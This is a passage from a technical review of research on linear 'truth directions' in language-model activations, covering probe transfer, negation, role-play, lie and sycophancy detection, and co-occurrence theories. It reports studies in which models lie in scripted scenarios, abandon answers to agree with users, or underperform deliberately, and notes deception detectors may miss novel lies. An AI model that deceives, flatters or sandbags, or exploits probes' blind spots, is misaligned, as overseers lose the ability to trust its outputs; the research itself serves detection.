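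A truth direction can still separate true from false statements after the model is trained further. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) estimated G once, in layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, from statements about cities and Spanish words and the negations of those statements. They then applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. On 200 held-out statements about the same subjects, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But with a cut-off that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, it identified only half of the true ones in the median model.

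Kumar and colleagues had trained 12 of these models on invented documents about the people who use AI assistants. Each model's documents described users as mainly helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals or getting a task done. The direction scored the description each model was trained on as more true than the other three. At most one of the four can be correct, so in most of these models a false claim scored highest. This result is some of the best evidence that the direction can misrepresent, as Harding's third condition requires. It also means that the direction follows what a model has learned, even where that differs from the facts.

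### Association and likely text

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". This association corresponds to P in the equation. Negation distinguishes it from truth, because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but leaves the association unchanged. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements mostly detects association. In the middle layers, it mostly detects something that reverses when "not" is added, as truth does.

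Comparisons of numbers provide another test, because "fifty-one" is no more closely associated with "sixty-two" in a true comparison than in a false one. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate along G but not along P, as expected if P represents association. But a probe could still be picking up whether the first number is larger, rather than truth. Such a feature would explain why "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, since the first number is larger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements.

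Negation also separates truth from likely text, as Marks and Tegmark showed with their negated Spanish translations. This test is less useful for the claims that Kumar and colleagues planted. In all 12 models, negation lowered the score of the model's own claim relative to the others, which rules out mere association. But the training documents probably made the claims more likely as text and their negations less likely, so a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks likely text would both produce this result.

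### Common opinion

Separating truth from common opinion requires falsehoods that many people accept. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used falsehoods from the past, such as the claim that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They trained probes on the data of Marks and Tegmark and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

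In Llama-3.3-70B trained to play historical characters, false claims that the characters would have accepted scored 0.43. The training had raised this score by only 0.05, so it was about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for falsehoods. These claims may score higher because people once accepted them, or just because they are less obviously false than "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Comparing their scores in the original model with those of equally subtle falsehoods that nobody ever accepted would distinguish the two explanations.

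Vicidomini's results are ambiguous in a similar way. The AUROC of a single direction fell from 0.79 on one collection of facts to 0.64 when the data also included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the greater variety of subjects, but it would also occur if the direction partly tracked popular belief.

However, the probes do not simply reflect what most people think. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour in general. In the misaligned Llama model, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible moved 28% of the way towards true. The training did not change public opinion about these events, so the shift must come from the model. The researchers acknowledge that their probes might be tracking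 how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear.

### What the speaker would assert

Another possible explanation is that a probe detects whether the current speaker would make the statement. In most datasets this matches whether the statement is true, because nobody in the text has a reason to say anything false, but the two can differ in role-play. After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama-3.3-70B identified itself as the character in 98% of its replies, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. If the probe detected what the speaker would assert, the score should have risen most of the way to 1.

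Role-play lowered the probe's scores for falsehoods in general, but less for those the character would have accepted. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores of these accepted falsehoods by 0.12. When challenged, models trained this way maintained such claims 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the simpler training. The claims a model makes and defends can therefore change a great deal while the probe's scores change little.

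Lies are a more direct test, because the speaker asserts something that the context shows to be false. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B scenarios that could lead it to lie. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about insects. Their classifier, which uses G and a correction for polarity, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 honest replies with 95% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 79%, although it had done as well as their classifier on simple statements about new topics. The test is small, and one of the researchers decided by hand which replies were lies.

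The speaker's answer can nevertheless dominate in later layers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a game in which a model must answer an ally truthfully and, when instructed to deceive, answer a rival falsely. Probes trained only on the ally's questions cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, because the two always agree on those questions. The arithmetic is the same as for negation, with the listener's role as ally or rival in place of polarity. On the rival's questions, these probes ranked true and false correctly in the middle layers and reversed them in later ones, as they would if the direction for the prescribed answer grew longer than G. With negation, the reversal comes early instead. A score below chance in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. Where labelled examples exist, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends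 training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, which is similar to training on both polarities to separate G from P.

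## One truth direction or many

A probe's training data must include negated statements to separate truth from polarity, and deceptive contexts to separate truth from the speaker's answer. Each addition makes one direction work on one more kind of text, so training on enough kinds might produce a direction that works on all of them. Researchers disagree about whether models have such a direction. Some have found a direction that works moderately well across dozens of datasets, while others have found a different direction for each task.

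### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first tested a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, the probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly. On eight other datasets, its accuracy was only 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

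They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, in which each text contains a right or wrong answer. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight, which covered short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives the average accuracy on these unseen tasks.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B chat | LLaMA-2-13B chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
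| Difference of means | 70.5% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 66.1% | 64.3% |

Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding tasks generally raised accuracy, so the variety of the data matters more than the amount. The probes used selected attention-head outputs, which gave better results than the residual stream.

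GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, so a probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style, which would carry over from one dataset to the next. Style can't explain everything, however, because Story Cloze, a set of short stories, comes with its own wrong endings, and the difference of means still reached 73% on it in the smaller LLaMA-2 model, against 57% for probability. Liu and colleagues left interventions to later work, so their result concerns only what a probe can read from the activations.

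### Different directions for different tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct, using the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. The probes worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on trivia, pronoun and mathematics questions in two of the models.

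Most probes also had an AUROC above 0.5 on other datasets. But Orgad and colleagues counted a probe that ranked everything backwards as a success, so even random probes would average slightly above 0.5. Most of the transfer also disappeared when they subtracted the AUROC of a simple baseline that used the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

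Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also measured the angles between probes. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, with activations mainly from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The probes for two sets of trivia questions had a cosine above 0.7, and each transferred well to the other set. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

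"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these angles. In 3,584 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have cosines within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a clear resemblance. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of the coordinates used. This low overlap is weak evidence for separate truth directions, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning and training a sparse probe selects almost arbitrarily among correlated ones.

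*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller cosines. For each of three tests (school science, biology and TruthfulQA), they averaged the difference between right and wrong answers over 50 questions. In two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the cosines between the three resulting directions were below 0.15. But an average over 50 questions is noisy. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratio they report for Llama-3.2-1B, even two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of 50 questions would have a cosine of only about 0.4.

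The two sides also measure different things. Liu and colleagues probed for the truth of statements given to a model, while Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues probed for the correctness of answers the model generates, a distinction drawn by Poulis and colleagues. In Mistral-7B, Orgad and colleagues could predict at the end of the question, before the model had generated anything, whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82. There is no answer to be true or false at that point, so the probe must be detecting something like the difficulty of the question. What makes a question hard differs between arithmetic and biology, so such a probe could fail to transfer between them even if the model had a single direction for the truth of statements.

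### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has some truth directions that work for every kind of statement, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of these directions.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statements, which were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in fiction. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, half of them false, and the ethical judgements came from an existing dataset. The researchers also used three published tests of deception, which covered insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, and built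 two datasets of their own.

The sycophancy dataset covers cases in which the model gives up its answer to agree with a user:

1. Ask the model a science or mathematics question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, after a short biography of an expert who says which answer they believe is right.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the expert's answer. This happened 8.5% of the time.
4. Pair each case with a control that has the same question and biography, but in which the expert names the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

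The model agrees with the expert in both halves of a pair, but only in the sycophantic half does it abandon its own answer.

In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

Logistic regression probes in layer 33 had AUROCs above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, although the researchers had chosen the layer and type of probe by how well they transferred between these kinds. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset.

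The failure on sycophancy has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent this kind of lie differently, or the probes may work poorly on exam questions. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts fail on statements that take several steps to check. Testing the same probes on right and wrong answers to these exam questions, with no expert in the prompt, would distinguish between these explanations.

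On the inverted dataset, the labels are the opposite of literal truth. A probe that followed literal truth whatever the prompt would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would have one near 1, so the 0.55 is in between. A probe trained on the inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so it seems to have learned a good deal about literal truth, with the sign flipped. The probe trained on everything must score true statements higher in one context and lower in the other, so it does not detect truth as Marks and Tegmark define it.

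### Comparing probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to transfer. The cosine between the probes for definitional and empirical truth was near zero, yet the first had an AUROC of 0.99 on the second's statements. They therefore weighted the cosine between probes w_A and w_B by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

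They call this the Mahalanobis cosine, although the usual Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ. Suppose test activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1.

| Probe A | Probe B | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0 |

In the first row, the probes point in nearly opposite directions but give similar scores, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. In the second row, the probes are almost parallel, but their scores are unrelated. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100, so a probe's weights can differ in thousands of directions with little effect on its scores.

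Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores, which makes the weighted cosine the correlation between those scores on the test data. Probe B separates its own dataset almost perfectly, so its scores nearly reproduce the labels, and a probe whose scores correlate with B's must also rank the statements well. The relationship also held in simulated data, with an R² of at least 0.95 for five different distributions, so it is not specific to truth or to language models. The weighted cosine cannot predict transfer to a new domain in advance, because it requires a probe already trained there.

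The weighted cosine shows that low ordinary cosines, like those in Azizian and colleagues' study, are not evidence of separate truth directions. The poor transfer in that study still needs an explanation.

### Removing directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by removing information from the activations and checking what was left. One of their methods, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, scales its direction v to length 1, and replaces every activation h with h − (v · h)v. A new probe trained on the result has to use a direction at right angles to the first. Repeating this on all datasets together gave five directions that each worked across domains. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading. After the researchers also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, probes trained on a single domain were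 still accurate there but close to chance elsewhere.

Finding five directions this way does not mean that the model has five separate signals. In the made-up example about animals and children's books, logistic regression used the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the second coordinate, which still separates the words with an AUROC of 0.78. The procedure would count this as a second animal direction, but both directions are parts of a single difference between the groups' averages, (4, 2). If we remove that difference of means instead, both groups have the same average, and logistic regression can no longer learn to separate them.

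LEACE, another method of concept erasure, makes the average activation the same for every label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a two-valued label such as true or false, this removes only one dimension. Ying and colleagues used it to erase each of the five kinds of truth in turn, then retrained their probes. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, as the method guarantees, but probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data. If all five kinds shared the same difference between true and false, erasing it for one would have erased it for all. The retrained probes still transferred to some domains but no longer to others. Ying and colleagues then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, in which subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity.

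Selective erasure is good evidence that the kinds of truth differ somewhere in the activations. It reveals little about how large or important the differences are, since even a small difference allows accurate classification if the activations vary little in that direction. A direction that works in only one domain may also be unrelated to truth. It could reflect how Gemini phrased its false statements about fiction, for example. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such cues.

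### Steering with general and specific directions

If the general direction helps produce a model's answers, moving activations along it should change them. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured log P(correct) − log P(wrong) before and after steering in layer 15. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. On the 10% of questions where the model was most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.

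These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by 1.05, and a decrease of 0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. When the model already preferred the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect. The experiment did not test random directions of the same length, so it does not show how much of the effect is specific to truth.

The comparison is also biased towards the specific directions, because many of them came from datasets of simple facts, much like the test questions, while the general direction came from data that included sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The result may therefore show only that factual directions help with factual questions. A fairer test would steer answers in several domains, including sycophancy, and check whether the general direction helps a little in all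 of them.

### Before and after chat training

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on all the kinds of truth except ethics and tested them on sycophancy in both types of model. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. The directions for factual truth and sycophancy were also less similar after chat training. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers restricted the size of the probes' weights more strongly.

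Chat models are more sycophantic than base models, and Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why. The comparison doesn't establish causation. Chat training could separate the two directions and so make the model more likely to give up its answer, or it could cause both changes independently. Following a model through the stages of chat training would show which change comes first, and moving the two directions back together would test whether the geometry affects behaviour.

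### Did the joint probe find a direction or build one?

A probe trained on all domains can succeed in every one of them by adding up directions that have nothing in common. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for general truth directions than Ying and colleagues take it to be. Let t again be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose each domain k has its own direction d_k, with all directions at right angles to each other and of length 1. In a model with only separate directions, the activation for a statement in domain k is t·d_k. In a model that also has a shared direction g, it is t(g + d_k).

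A probe trained on domain 1 is d₁ in the first model and g + d₁ in the second. Adding the probes for domains 1, 2 and 3 gives d₁ + d₂ + d₃ in the first and 3g + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ in the second. The table shows the scores of true statements.

| Probe | Tested on | Separate directions | Shared direction as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | Domain 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Domains 1, 2 and 3 | Domain 2 | 1 | 4 |
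| Domains 1, 2 and 3 | Domain 4 | 0 | 3 |

The joint probe works on the domains it was trained on in both models. Only the first and last rows distinguish the two models, because they test a probe on a domain it was not trained on. For sycophancy, Ying and colleagues found poor transfer between single domains but a successful joint probe, which is what separate directions would produce. The transfer among their five kinds of truth, however, requires something shared.

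With thousands of dimensions, there is almost certainly a direction that separates the average activations of true and false statements in every domain. If no domain's difference between these averages is a linear combination of the other domains' differences, some direction w has a dot product of 1 with every difference. How accurately w classifies individual statements depends on how much their activations vary along it for reasons other than truth.

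Studies that hold out whole domains report different results. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven tasks and tested it on the remaining one. Its performance dropped substantially whichever task they held out, and a non-linear probe with 16 specialised parts did no better. Liu and colleagues trained on far more datasets and reached 70% to 77% accuracy on new tasks, which suggests a shared but fairly weak component. These results may not conflict, because Liu and colleagues probed answers supplied to the model, while Azizian and colleagues probed the model's own answers.

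Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the plain sum of seven separate probes. They argue that the directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But the sum would work just as well if all seven directions were identical, because adding copies of a direction changes only its length.

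Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", and that only the specific ones affect the output. That would explain their steering results. They call a direction a truth direction if a probe can read truth from it, whether or not the model uses it, so a sum of specific directions counts as a general one. Such a sum would be useful for monitoring a model on the kinds of statement that the training data covers, but it would not help with a new kind of deception. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss one.

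A decisive test would need three things:

- Researchers would leave out entire domains, including sycophancy, and check whether transfer to them improves as the training data covers more domains.
- They would swap the labels "true" and "false" in a random half of the domains and train the joint probe again. If it did just as well, its success would be no evidence of anything shared. The expectation-inverted data come close to this control, since their labels oppose literal truth and the joint probe still fits them.
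- They would steer with a general direction from some domains and measure its effect in others, against random directions of the same length.

### One dimension or several

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions the signal takes up within one dataset. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) examined pairs of right and wrong answers in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They conclude that nearly all of the signal is a single shift between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and that removing this direction reduces detection to chance. But removing the difference of means always reduces linear probes to chance, as in the animal example, no matter how many features contribute to the difference. Their comparison of classifiers is more informative, because none of twelve more elaborate designs beat ordinary logistic regression,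 which reached an AUROC of 0.952.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes on TruthfulQA worked best with two to eight dimensions in 11 models. With 32 dimensions, the AUROC for GPT-2 fell from 0.76 to 0.62, because the extra dimensions mostly added noise. They could flip the predicted correctness by swapping at most five dimensions between right and wrong answers. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters.

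Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) found a much larger number of directions in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They kept only the directions in which the activations of Gemma-2-2B varied most. With 64 directions, probes trained on trivia questions retained 85% of their above-chance performance on similar questions, but only 56% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. Transfer to PopQA was unaffected with 256 directions and disappeared with 16. This is consistent with the lower counts because Cho and colleagues chose dimensions by their relation to the labels, not by variance. When directions are chosen by variance, a single direction with little variance would be included only after hundreds of others.

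Bhandari and colleagues also suggest a different reason for poor transfer: ordinary probes learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word alone could reveal the label. These probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. They beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

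Bhandari and colleagues' best probes were non-linear, which they interpret as evidence that one direction misses part of the signal. The labels may be responsible instead. If one coordinate is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another is 1 for an added "True" and −1 for an added "False", the label is the product of the two, which no weighted sum of coordinates can reproduce. A non-linear probe can compute this product even if correctness itself lies along one direction. But such a probe could also multiply the added word by the length of the answer, which would bring the shortcut back. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

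Vicidomini argues that the number of truth dimensions depends on which facts a model has learned. In small models, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on carefully chosen facts, only 0.051 below a probe that used the whole activation. On more varied material, the gap grew to 0.203, which Vicidomini attributes to facts that the models haven't learned. But the second probe used the same activations, so they must contain some signal that the single direction misses, whether weakly stored knowledge or wording that reveals the answer.

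All of Vicidomini's categories consist of facts that a model has to recall, and their truth directions have an average similarity of 0.798. He predicts that a direction for arithmetic, where a model has to compute the answer, would have a positive but lower similarity to them. If the arithmetic direction were orthogonal to the others, the shared geometry would apply only to stored facts. In a larger model, Poulis and colleagues' probes for one-step sums transferred well to statements about cities, which makes orthogonality less likely for simple arithmetic. Their probes for two-step sums transferred only weakly unless the prompt asked about correctness.

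## How text statistics could produce both structures

Most of the studies so far describe structures in trained models without explaining why training produces them. Two theories offer explanations based on patterns in the training text. One derives the geometry of nested categories from how often words appear near each other. The other derives a truth direction from the assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

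### Distance in WordNet and distance in text

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear close together in text. Let P_ij be the share of all pairs of nearby words that consist of words i and j, and P_i the share of word i on its own. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The departure from chance is

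M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M_ij is 0 when words i and j co-occur as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word. The dot product of two of these vectors is approximately M_ij, so the co-occurrence counts largely determine the geometry of the vectors.

Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences within 16 words in English Wikipedia. The average M_ij fell roughly exponentially with the number of links d between two words in WordNet, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d). The last column of the table converts f(d) back into a ratio.

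| Links | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Individual pairs scatter around these averages. The theory ignores the scatter and treats M_ij as a function of distance alone.

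### Seven words about organisms

Suppose the vocabulary has seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The values of f(d) for every pair of words form a 7 × 7 matrix M. An eigenvector of M is a list of values, one per word, that M only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in the space of word vectors, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the words spread along that direction.

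The tree's symmetry allows only two kinds of eigenvector. A scaling mode gives the same value to every word on a level. A splitting mode gives opposite values to the two branches below some word and 0 to everything else. Multiplying by M never mixes the two kinds, because swapping two branches leaves all distances unchanged. For example, "organism" is as far from "plant" as from "animal", so if a pattern is positive on plants and negative on animals, the contributions from the two branches cancel at "organism".

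The split between plants and animals combines two patterns. The first gives 1/√2 to "plant" and −1/√2 to "animal". The second gives ½ to "flower" and "tree" and −½ to "bird" and "fish". For these two patterns, M reduces to a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11), where

- 1.80 = f(0) − f(2)
- 0.74 = √2 [f(1) − f(3)]
- 2.11 = f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)

Its larger eigenvalue is 2.71. Along the corresponding direction, "plant" lies at 0.74, "flower" and "tree" at 0.64, "organism" at 0, "bird" and "fish" at −0.64 and "animal" at −0.74.

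The split between "bird" and "fish" has only one pattern, because neither word has anything below it. Its eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, which is also the upper-left entry of the 2 × 2 matrix. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of its upper-left corner, so the plant-animal split spreads the words at least as widely as the bird-fish split. Nava and Wyart prove that this holds at every level of a binary tree, for any f that falls with distance. If f is also positive, the direction with the largest eigenvalue is a scaling mode in which all values have the same sign.

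| Eigenvalue | Positive values | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words | none |
| 2.71 | plant, flower, tree | animal, bird, fish |
| 1.80 | bird | fish |
| 1.80 | flower | tree |

The other three eigenvalues, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, belong to patterns that contrast words on different levels. If different words co-occurred only by chance, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967 and no split would stand out. So a modest excess, 1.8 times chance for a word and its parent and less for other pairs of different words, is enough to make the broad division account for the most variance. The theorem does not cover the order in which a model learns the divisions, so it is compatible with Orhan and colleagues' finding that broad categories do not form earlier in training.

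### Tests on real word vectors

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 15-word trees from WordNet for each of 21 top words. For each tree, they compared the k directions of greatest variation in the real vectors with the k directions that the fitted curve predicts. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and k/15 on average for random directions. Both word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did.

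A second control shuffled the vectors only within each tree. This kept the same vectors and dot products and changed only each word's place in the tree. The unshuffled vectors still did better. Whitening cannot be the cause either, because the match persisted without it.

The result for Gemma is weaker evidence about where the structure comes from than it may seem, because the theorem requires only that dot products fall with distance in the tree. A model that had learned its categories from dictionary definitions could have vectors with the same property. For word2vec, the cause must be co-occurrence, because the model learns from nothing else.

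Co-occurrence also reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues reported. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from only the fitted curve and the WordNet distances, then repeated Park and colleagues' 70% test on them. The steps from parent to child were nearly at right angles to the parent, as in Gemma, though with more scatter. Shuffling the vectors across words moved the angles away from 90°. The artificial vectors contain no information beyond the average co-occurrence at each distance, so near-right angles are not evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

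The near-right angles result from the shared component described earlier, which here comes from the positive dot products between animal words. This account predicts that a group such as "animals whose names start with B" would also produce near-right angles with "animal". It also predicts that sibling categories will be similar, since "bird" has a dot product of 0.17 with "fish" and only 0.01 with "tree".

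The right angles hold for category averages, not for single words. In the seven-word example, the step from the word "animal" to the word "bird" makes an angle of 127° with the word "animal".

### Where the co-occurrence theory stops

Nava and Wyart kept only words with one clear meaning, which left 11,735, and gave each word a single parent. The theory doesn't cover words with several meanings, such as "bat", or items with two parents. The tests used only trees in which every word above the lowest level has exactly two children. The proof extends to trees with any fixed number of children per word, but WordNet's branches differ in size and shape, and its modes divide only approximately into scaling and splitting modes.

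The larger gap is between word2vec and transformers, because no theory yet derives a large language model's vectors from its training text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) takes a first step with formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. The formulas matched the weights of a model trained on natural text, even somewhat beyond that early stage. Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern only weakly in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, although they gave the models single words and names with no surrounding sentence.

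Co-occurrence can influence word vectors indirectly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski, Nava, Wyart and colleagues (2026) present a related theory about words for times and places. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and the theory predicts that the vectors for the months then form a circle, as they do in language models. The researchers then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their counts. Word vectors computed from the remaining counts still placed the months in a circle, in the right order.

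Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", so it carries information about where both months belong. The same is probably true of categories. Even if we deleted every passage that mentions both birds and animals, "bird" would still share many neighbouring words with other animal words.

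### True statements as clues to other statements

Word co-occurrence can explain why a model associates "Paris" with "France", but not why a direction separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that truth directions arise from the co-occurrence of whole statements. According to its truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Recognising the first claim as false therefore helps a model predict the second.

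*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes an earlier form of this idea, that truthful writers resemble one another and that models infer from a text which kind of writer produced it. In that account, a model could use style to identify the kind of writer, but Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can learn to track truth even when true and false statements don't differ in style.

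Their evidence that real text has this property is indirect. It comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled events. About 2.1% of the events counted as certainly false, and two events from the same document were both false about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09% of pairs instead of 0.044%). But Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge only from the text whether an event happened. In the sentence "She did not win the medal", the win counts as a false event, though the sentence may well be true. The clustering is therefore of events that texts deny, not of false statements.

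### A comparison that becomes a direction

To study the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on artificial four-token sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", which consist of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random.

Suppose there are 512 attributes and ρ is 0.99. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't use the first pair should give "Tokyo" a probability of 99% and spread the rest evenly. When the example is false, the model's loss on a typical random attribute is then 15.6 bits. A model that detects that the first pair is false can spread its prediction evenly over all 512 attributes, which reduces the loss to 9 bits. Averaged over all examples, detecting whether the first pair is false lowers the loss by about 0.08 bits. The reduction is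 greatest, at nearly 1 bit, when half of the examples are false.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages over all tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step that divides the activation by its length. Only the matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average, is trained. Write in_France for the direction that represents "France" as an input and out_Paris for the direction that raises the score of "Paris" as the next token, with all such directions at right angles. With every learned coefficient set to 1 for simplicity, training leads to

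W(France) = out_Paris − in_France

W(Paris) = in_France − out_Paris

W(Rome) = in_Italy − out_Rome

The contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel exactly, while those of "France" and "Rome" leave four terms with a total squared length of 4. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter activation than a false one.

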